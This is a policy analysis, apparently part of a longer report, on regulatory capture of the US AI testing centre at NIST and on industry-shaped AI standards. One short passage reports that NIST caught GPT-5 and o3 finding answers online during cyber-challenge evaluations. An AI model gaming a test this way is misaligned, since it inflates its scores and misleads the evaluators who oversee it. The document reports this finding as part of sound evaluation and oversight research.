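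### DeepSeek V4 Pro and later Chinese models

The centre dealt with some of these complaints when it tested a newer model in April 2026. It stated in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. The staff reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check their set-up, and published their method for combining the scores.

That method treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

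pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre estimates the models' abilities from all the results, then puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

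The table has six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cyber challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
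| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

The centre concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but on DeepSeek's own benchmarks the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, because V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on familiar public tests and fell well behind on the first three tests in the table. The centre gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so cyber and abstract reasoning made up two-fifths of the total, though V4 Pro had only one test in each. The centre estimated the cyber score from only some of the tasks.

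Using less familiar tests is reasonable, because a developer may have trained its model on public ones. But PortBench is private, and outsiders have only the centre's word that it chose the benchmarks in advance. It is somewhat reassuring that for GLM-5.2 the centre reused eight of the nine benchmarks and dropped the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. An older outside estimate is also similar. In April 2025 the policy researcher Tim Fist told the House science committee that DeepSeek's best models were about eight months behind.

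The cost finding favoured DeepSeek this time, and the centre listed it among its key findings. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks in its tests worked on that model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. The same report also contains plenty of criticism, for example that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

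The individual reports therefore look reasonably fair, but the centre's choice of which models to report on is lopsided. Since December 2024 it has published no report on an unreleased American model and at least five on Chinese models, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025. These five reports include American models mainly for comparison. Much of the imbalance comes from an instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

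American developers benefit from this policy even if they never asked for it. In July 2026 the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued that restrictions would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that officials had already dropped several such proposals because they might stifle innovation. The centre's reports could help justify a ban, but they had not led to one in those cases.

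### Findings that companies would not have chosen

NIST named OpenAI in a study of cheating, which a tester that wanted to protect the company could easily have avoided. It reported that GPT-5 had found answers online in three attempts at a set of 40 cyber challenges, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. The centre found no such cases among the models it examined from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The cheating was minor, but it made OpenAI's models look slightly better than they were.

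The centre found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which is good evidence that its testers looked hard. But OpenAI disclosed the flaws itself, so the finding is weaker evidence that the centre can publish bad news without a company's consent.

NDTV wrote that the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates language models. That seems unfair for Chinese models, because the centre's reports on them describe the benchmarks, computing budgets and settings in some detail. NIST has also published guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation. The criticism is much fairer for unreleased American models, because since 2024 the centre has rarely named the ones it tested. Its published methods are good, but they don't prove that it has used the same methods in private tests.

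### Industry or the White House?

Industry and politicians would often want different things from the centre, so one way to judge which had more influence in 2026 is to ask who wanted each event. If the industry had controlled the White House, it would have had little reason to object to Burns, who had worked for two of the leading developers. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power, while White House officials halted its public assessments. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. According to NDTV, the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre.

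Anthropic's experience in June also fits political control. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said the administration had never wanted the company's models to go offline but its "hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and Axios attributed the breakdown partly to personality clashes. Whichever side was right, a leading developer could not stop the department that houses the centre from restricting two of the developer's products.

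Political control therefore explains the events of 2026 better than capture by the industry as a whole. But industry can also influence the centre through the White House. Trump's first two AI advisers, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from technology investment. Both have left those posts, though the Associated Press reports that Sacks now sits on Trump's technology advisory council. If companies already influence the president, moving the centre's leaders closer to the White House lets those companies influence the testers more directly. The feud with Anthropic may also help its rivals, although there is no public evidence that any of them encouraged it.

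Political control could do as much damage as capture. Officials could withhold a bad result about a company they liked, or use one against a company they disliked, and the public would find it hard to detect either.

The events of 2026 also can't explain why the centre published nothing on unreleased American models in 2025. Its new instructions, a staff shortage or the developers' wishes could each be the reason.

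### Does the evidence meet the standard of proof?

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately helped cause that shift.

The public interest here can be defined as having the centre test dangerous abilities competently, tell developers and agencies what it finds, and publish what it safely can. The institute did most of this in 2024, so critics can compare later years with that record. The definition is specific enough to debate, and a defender of secrecy might reject the part about publishing.

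The evidence of a shift is incomplete. The centre has stopped publishing reports on unreleased American models, which spares their developers embarrassment. Public records can't show whether its staff have also softened private findings or chosen easier tests. The published comparisons with Chinese models give no clear sign of either.

The events of 2026 do not meet the requirement that industry acted deliberately, because government officials reportedly made the main decisions and OpenAI opposed the weakening of the centre. The evidence of capture is stronger for the centre's 2025 redesign. OpenAI's proposal is on record and part of the redesign resembled it, but nobody has shown that the proposal caused the redesign.

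Public records cannot settle whether companies caused the silence about American models in 2025. The most useful evidence would be the publication clauses in their agreements, which would show whether a developer can block a report.

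## Do industry-shaped standards entrench the largest developers?

A technical standard can protect large companies from competition even if nobody has captured the body that wrote it. In AI, the argument is that the largest developers give the centre their models and help with its research, so its tests tend to suit products like theirs. Customers, insurers, courts and legislators then treat those tests as normal practice, and any developer that wants their business or approval has to run them. The specialists, secure computers and lawyers needed for this cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or ten million, so a small company pays far more per customer.

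Developers that publish their models' weights may find a standard impossible to meet, however much they spend. If the standard requires a developer to monitor how people use a model, or to withdraw the model after an incident, a company that has already released the weights can't comply. The requirement may be reasonable, but it would still help companies that sell access to private models.

### Why a company might welcome a costly rule

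*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. A company that cuts prices to drive out a rival loses money at once and may never get it back. If it can raise the rival's costs instead, the rival produces less, the price rises, and the company gains immediately, even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company. Another is an industry-wide wage agreement, which did more harm to small companies that relied on labour than to large ones that relied on machines.

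Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. The dominant company gains if the rule raises the market price by more than its own average cost, which happens when

1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)) > ΔAC / ΔMC

Here σ is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how strongly customers react to a price change, and εₛ measures how strongly the small companies react to one. ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in what it costs a small company to produce one more unit. If σ is 0.6, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the left side is about 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the small companies' cost per extra unit would then benefit the dominant company if its average cost rises by less than 44 cents.

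Testing before release doesn't fit this formula well, because a developer pays for the tests once per model and they add almost nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. Salop and Scheffman also note that higher average costs can make some small companies leave and discourage others from entering. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, model fixed costs directly and work out the range of costs over which the strategy is profitable. If the cost is too low to keep anyone out, both large and small companies pay it.

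Salop and Scheffman note that such a rule may leave customers better off despite a higher price if it also increases demand. A testing standard could increase demand by giving a hospital good reason to trust a model it would otherwise have avoided.

### The same cost for a small and a large company

Suppose that meeting a testing standard costs $2 million a year and a lighter version costs $200,000. The figures in this table are invented.

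| Annual revenue | $20 million | $600 million | $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if everyone has full duties | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Share of revenue | 10% | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| Cost if full duties start at $500 million | $200,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Share of revenue | 1% | 0.33% | 0.04% |

Without a threshold, the smallest company's burden as a share of revenue is 250 times the largest's. A revenue threshold of $500 million, as in the California and New York laws, reduces this to 25 times, and a burden of 1% of revenue is unlikely to close a company. The threshold also does little to discourage growth, because a company that crosses it pays an extra $1.8 million a year, or about 0.36% of its revenue.

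Comparing the cost of testing with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a start-up that builds frontier models, because investors pay most of its bills. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, takes about 70 million hours of chip time if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. The $2 million for testing would add 1.4%, and investors who can pay for the training can probably pay for the tests.

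The entrenchment argument is stronger for companies that don't train frontier models. A start-up might spend $100,000 adapting a free model for use in law firms. The full tests would cost 20 times that. No state would require them, but a large customer could, because a statutory threshold doesn't limit what a bank or an insurer may ask for in a contract.

### Who takes part in NIST's consortium?

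The institute's consortium of outside supporters, formed in 2024, is now the NIST AI Consortium. NIST lists about 190 members as of 20 October 2026, including all five developers with testing agreements, as well as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia. More than 40 are universities or parts of them. The consortium also includes independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, smaller AI companies such as Cohere and ElevenLabs, and a few civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum. When NIST renamed the group in May 2026, it said the consortium had once had more than 280 members. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay, which may explain much of the fall.

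NIST admits qualified organisations to the consortium on a first-come, first-served basis, but expects them to contribute expertise, models, data, computing or meeting space. A large developer can spare several engineers for this work, while a company of ten people may struggle to spare one. Outsiders can see from the list which organisations are members, but not who attends or whose suggestions NIST adopts. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

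According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the new agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one set paragraph, and a member that wants to publish an opinion article should send NIST the draft for clearance. A small company that thought a document favoured its larger rivals would apparently need NIST's approval to publish a complaint about the consortium.

One of the consortium's six task groups works on a "zero draft" of a standard for testing AI. NIST writes zero drafts to give formal standards bodies a nearly complete text to start from. NIST proposes a topic, publishes an outline, takes comments from anyone who sends them, and revises the draft before handing it over. Another zero draft, on documents that describe a model to the public, reached its first full version in July 2026.

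According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the testing draft will go to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and the international committee takes it up, NIST will have no more say over the final text than a typical contributor. Companies with enough staff to attend for years may then have much more influence over the text than NIST does.

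NIST's draft outline is unlikely to do much to shield the largest developers from competition. NIST considers the field too unsettled for detailed technical rules, so the outline covers definitions, objectives and ways to choose a method, and leaves particular methods to an appendix. A small developer could probably follow such a standard with the tests it already has. However, the outline emphasises governance processes, which require paperwork that costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

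The administration wants industry to lead in setting standards. When Lutnick relaunched the centre in 2025, the Commerce Department told it to help industry develop voluntary standards and to ensure American "dominance" of international ones. In February 2026 the centre began an initiative to promote industry-led standards for AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, praised the zero drafts and supported industry-led, consensus-based standards.

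### The EU's committee on AI standards

The EU ties standards more closely to law. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard for a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding requirements. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to identify the committee's members from LinkedIn and other public pages. The organisation campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so it is not a neutral source. It identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%.

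The European Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the study missed at least a quarter of them. It also relied largely on what people wrote about themselves. This may have inflated the share of consultants, who have more reason than most to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. Company representatives, not counting consultants, made up 38% of the people identified. Nearly a quarter of them, or roughly 13 people, worked for American corporations, and about as many people represented civil society.

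Headcount therefore doesn't show that the largest companies dominate the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews are better evidence, though several interviewees were anonymous. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries who gave similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A member of one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work there and at most five wrote the standards.

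*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, also concludes that large technology companies have disproportionate influence over standards committees. It reports that their staff attend for up to 80 hours a week, presumably counting several people's time together, while small companies and civil society groups lack the money and time to take part.

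The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that an industry majority was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws. It also pointed to transparency as a principle in the standards bodies' code of conduct. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the same code forbids participants to reveal who else attended. After the group complained, the European Ombudsman announced in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) that it was investigating the Commission's oversight.

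Large companies did not always get the standards they wanted. American companies pressed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. Other members objected that it dealt with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act deals with product safety. The Commission also thought it wrongly defined risk as risk to the organisation instead of to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act. The argument took more than a year, and small companies probably suffered most from the delay, because they can't afford lawyers to tell them what the law requires when there is no standard to follow.

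### What do the companies want?

In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. The same month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic alone of the same thing and blamed the company for state laws he said were hurting start-ups.

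Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied to Ng in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the fear, but we learn little from it about why they lobby. Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had asked for California's SB 53 to exempt businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Given the arithmetic above, the exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals with costs. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can want start-ups to buy its model without wanting them to build competing ones.

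Ng, LeCun and Sacks also had interests at stake, though that doesn't make them wrong. LeCun's employer, Meta, was then publishing its models' weights, and Ng and Sacks had both invested in start-ups.

The companies' record on actual bills is more informative than their motives. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. If they had wanted a high barrier to entry, they could have supported it. Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The accusation of seeking strict rules therefore fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole, and sincere concern about safety would also explain Anthropic's position.

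Other critics think large developers mostly want weak rules. Corporate Europe Observatory reached this conclusion about the EU's standards. In spring 2025, it and the German group LobbyControl argued that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and lobbied to weaken it, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. OpenAI's requests for relief from state law also fit this view.

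Puller (2006) modelled companies whose innovations influence how strict a regulator will be. If a company finds a better way to comply, the regulator may tighten the rule, which costs the company money but may cost its rivals more. Whether the company wants a tighter rule depends on which effect is larger. A developer that already tests its models for biological risks might therefore support a law requiring such tests but oppose one that could delay its next launch.

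Weak standards can also entrench large companies. A standard that requires long documents and regular management reviews, but never rules out a dangerous model, is expensive for a small company and does little for the public. Ng and Corporate Europe Observatory could then both be right about the same standard.

### Trusted partners and close contact

Early access to a covered frontier model could give a trusted partner an advantage over its competitors, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that no public criteria determine who gets early access. Suppose two companies sell security software to hospitals, and one gets a powerful new model six weeks before the other. The company with the model can find and fix flaws that its competitor's tools miss, and use the results to win contracts.

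Early access may also help the developer. If officials mostly approve the customers it proposes, the developer can offer early access as part of a sale, which a smaller developer without a covered model cannot do. The effect depends on whom officials approve. Early access would help a rural hospital or a community bank catch up with large organisations that have their own security teams.

The review also puts a burden on leading developers that their followers avoid. A developer whose best model falls just short of the cyber threshold can launch without waiting for the government's review, and may use the time to catch up. In this way the executive order works against entrenchment, at least until the followers reach the threshold.

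Through contact with the centre, the five developers with agreements learn which dangers worry the government. This could help them sell to it, since the centre's work on federal purchasing covers AI for USAi, a federal service for agencies, according to NIST. A company that the centre has already tested for other reasons would probably find later tests easier to prepare for.

All five developers with agreements are among the largest or best-funded in the field, but this doesn't show that the centre favours them. Its job is to test the most capable models, and its budget of about $10 million a year is too small to test every start-up's models. There is no public record of a small developer being refused an agreement. Having an agreement also didn't protect Anthropic from export controls.

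### What happened after the EU's data protection law

Economists have measured how regulation affects competition in other industries. One of the closest cases is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor counts and social media buttons. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using software that appeared to be a user in France. A browser has to contact each supplier when it loads a page, so the software could record which suppliers a site used. The first data set had over 375,000 website-supplier pairs.

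One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. Both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

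The large suppliers gained because the websites that were their customers changed their behaviour. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because they offered a better product or lower legal risk. They found no sign that users' consent choices caused the change. Something similar could happen in AI even if every small developer could pay for testing. A cautious bank might choose a model from a company that works with the government because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

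The drop is good evidence of a short-term effect, since three-quarters of it came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret because the industry had been growing for years and there was no clean comparison group of websites unaffected by the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have brought suppliers back once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. With steady enforcement, the concentration might have lasted longer. The study measured market shares and not prices, so it can't show whether customers paid more.

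Some small companies can also gain from regulation. Use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled after the law took effect, and independent AI evaluators could benefit similarly from a testing standard.

### What is missing for AI

No comparable measurement exists for AI testing. Neither the centre nor the five developers have published how much staff time, computing or delay an evaluation involves for a company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $2 million in the example is too high or too low. The state laws are too new to provide evidence, and the renamed consortium can hardly have changed the market yet, since it expected to resume serious work only in August 2026.

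Even with better data, there are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison like the one with 27,000 websites. If one dropped out, chip prices or the loss of key staff might explain it just as well as a testing standard. Researchers could learn more by recording which models several thousand businesses use before and after a standard takes effect, and checking whether those businesses move towards developers with government agreements.

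They could also check who shaped the standard. Comments on NIST's zero drafts become part of the public record, so anyone can compare a company's proposed wording with the next version. That comparison will be harder once a draft reaches the international committee.

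## Which safeguards would reduce the risk of capture?

The centre depends on developers for unreleased models, and on political officials for its funding, its leaders and permission to publish. A safeguard may reduce one kind of dependence without affecting the other. For example, White House officials reportedly halted the centre's assessments in June 2026, and a ban on hiring from industry would not have stopped them.

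### A legal mandate, a budget and a right of access

Congress could write the centre's duties into law and fund it for several years at a time. An administration could then no longer close the centre on its own, and a company that wanted it closed would have to win a vote in Congress.

A statute doesn't guarantee that an agency can do its job. Congress established CISA, one of the three agencies behind the classified benchmark, in 2018, but the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. A White House budget proposal would cut another $700 million.

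Fees from developers might be steadier. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these now cover most of the cost of its work on human drugs. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first, so companies can regularly bargain over how the agency works. Congress could set the centre's fee by a formula and require developers to pay it whatever the tests found. Raising $50 million a year, five times the centre's present allocation, would cost five developers an average of $10 million each.

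Congress has less power to protect the centre's director. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss the single head of a consumer finance regulator. Congress could instead put a testing body in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on its behalf. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term that the president can't end early. Such a body could test models and report on them, but it could not constitutionally enforce the law.

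If the centre had a legal right of access to models, a developer could not lawfully stop supplying them after a critical report. The European Commission already has such a right, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create one in the United States. The law would have to cover versions with reduced safeguards and set a minimum time for testing. Otherwise a company could comply by handing over the public version the day before launch. The centre would probably still lose some informal help, such as the internal documents that Anthropic gave testers, unless the law specifically required it.

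### Limits on jobs and shareholdings

It is already a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless an exemption applies. Officials negotiating for a job with a company must also step back from matters that affect it. For a year after leaving government, senior officials may not lobby their old agency. But these rules don't stop a tester from joining a company the month after finishing a report on its model.

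Congress could ban the centre's staff from joining AI developers for a year or more after they leave, so that they couldn't expect a quick reward for leniency. The ban would make the centre less attractive to specialists who can already earn far more in industry. The evidence that it would help is also mixed. American patent examiners favoured their future employers, but lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission mostly seemed to impress theirs by being tough.

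A milder rule would require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies and bar them from working on a former employer's models for a year or two. Collin Burns accepted the first condition when he gave up his Anthropic shares to become director. The second could weaken testing at a very small centre, since a former OpenAI researcher may be the person best able to find faults in OpenAI's models.

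### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would make it harder for a company or a politician to suppress unfavourable test results. Officials can suppress findings without an industry's encouragement. NIST reportedly withheld a finished study of weaknesses in AI systems to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

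The law could require the centre to publish a summary of its testing within a fixed time after each model's release. The summary would include the model's name, the areas tested, the time and access the testers had, any serious faults, and what the developer did about them. The centre would keep its test questions and attack methods secret, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could check what it had left out.

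Even a summary can show an attacker which model to try. Software security researchers partly solve the same problem by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so the company has time to act but can't delay publication indefinitely. A deadline works badly for models with public weights, because developers can't repair them after release.

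### Seats for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, argued in 1991 that regulators and companies cooperate best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but that capture is also most likely under these conditions. Their remedy, "tripartism", adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Other groups can compete for the seat, so a group that becomes too friendly with the industry may lose it.

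Laffont and Tirole's model of hidden evidence helps to explain why involving a third party might reduce the risk of capture. Suppose a company could offer a single official favours worth nearly $1 million to hide a result, so that a $1 million reward would be enough to get the official to report it. If three people in separate organisations know the result and any of them can publish it, the company has to divide the same amount among all three, so a reward of about $333,000 each is enough. This extension of the model assumes that the three don't collude and that secrecy rules allow them to publish the result.

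American law already gives outsiders some of these rights in other fields. The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters, and a workers' representative may accompany a federal safety inspector. At the centre, a public-interest group could nominate a few specialists with security clearances to help plan tests and read the results. The group would have little to challenge in court at present, because the centre makes no formal decision about a release. Congress would first have to create a formal decision that a court could review, such as a decision to withhold a finding.

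Giving more people access raises the risk of leaks, and lawsuits take time. A group may also have ties to developers through its donors or staff. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves warned that an overzealous group could wreck useful cooperation. Tripartism has no track record in AI testing, so its value there is theoretical.

### Research centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps set a secret benchmark and then decides which models pass it. In an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed that federally funded research and development centres do the testing instead. These are non-profit or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. She named four, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres' agreements with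 their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

The Defense Department would assign each submitted model to a research centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre's staff would test the model in an isolated environment and keep full logs. Their classified report would state, for each standard, whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell below it or gave an unclear result. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work this way when it buys cloud computing. Independent assessors examine the service, and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

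The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) estimates that the full proposal would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, or very roughly $1.5 million each. These are planning figures, and the Defense Department would have to make a formal estimate.

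Liu considered giving the work to the AI testing centre but thought its budget was too small for it to produce enough evaluations within the order's 30 days. This objection is weak because, in its first year, her own plan needs three to seven times the centre's annual allocation, and Congress could give that money to the centre. Her other reason is more persuasive, since the order keeps authority with national security agencies and the centre isn't one.

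The plan would make testers financially independent of developers, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay the research centres, give them their tasks and receive their reports. It also buys AI systems. Because the reports would be classified, the public couldn't tell whether the NSA director had followed them. Liu concedes that research centres are not perfectly insulated, and that GAO has raised concerns about non-competitive contracts and work drifting beyond its original purpose. Developers could still refuse to take part.

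An older plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre could compete with industry for specialists more easily than a normal government office can, which would help with the shortage of expertise that makes a tester rely on companies.

The second part of Liu's memo deals with favouritism in choosing trusted partners. NIST would publish selection criteria after taking public comments. Her draft criteria are a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to protect the model, a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage, and records of how the partner uses the model. A company could have a business relationship with the developer, but that could not be the reason for choosing the company.

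She points to a similar problem at CISA, which set up a group to work with industry in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly the biggest cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join. The proposed criteria would cost about $2.5 million to write and less than $1 million a year to maintain. That makes them among the easiest safeguards to justify, though officials would struggle to measure whether a public benefit matches a commercial advantage.

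### Auditors whom the companies pay

Private auditors could add expertise without enlarging the government. California's governor signed two laws on them in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote one of them, SB 813, which his office called a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

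The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for officially designated "independent verification organizations". These auditors must be free from the client's control, but the client may pay them at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report their findings. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives the companies a say in the standards that auditors will apply to them.

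Earlier drafts would have protected certified developers in court. One made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage, and a later one created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This removes a strong reason for developers to look for a lenient auditor.

From 1 January 2029, the other law requires auditors to register if they check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who had a significant role in the audited work at the client within the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped a proposed 12-month ban on joining the client after the audit. Under the law, reasonable pay from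 the client is not in itself a conflict of interest, and the auditor's report goes to the client.

Registration doesn't test an auditor's competence, and the state can do little to judge competence while the methods are unsettled. A California Chamber of Commerce representative called an earlier version of the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The worry is reasonable, but rules on conflicts of interest don't depend on better tests.

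Under both laws the developer can still choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that is too strict may lose the client. A similar problem arose in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a field experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of plants. Auditors for these plants were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated by other teams. They were about 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

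The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from changing who paid. It is still the best reason for a public body to assign AI auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of their regulator. Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat, because a second team may get a different result from the same model by using it more skilfully. Random assignment would also need a large pool of qualified auditors, which AI may not yet have.

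### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept outside evaluators who would work inside the companies. These evaluators could examine a model during training and while only employees were using it, months before a test of the finished version. They could also see whether anyone acted on their findings. The centre's agreements are not known to give its staff comparable access.

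Evaluators risk coming to see the company's problems as its staff do. American bank supervisors have long had broad legal rights to information, and some of their examiners work full-time at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. These examiners were public employees whom the banks could not dismiss, so the danger is probably greater for an evaluator the developer appoints and pays.

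Embedded evaluators would be more independent if a public body chose and paid them, and moved them between companies every year or two. They would also need the right to report serious findings to the centre without the company's approval, and protection from removal for doing so. Some outside evaluators have published critical findings without all of these safeguards, as METR and Redwood Research did after OpenAI invited them to examine the Hugging Face attack. But a company that has only made a pledge can decide not to invite them next time.

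### Testing without the companies' permission

In spring 2026 GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers, and published the results on 18 November. Anyone can open an account with these services, so GAO needed neither an agreement nor a right of access.

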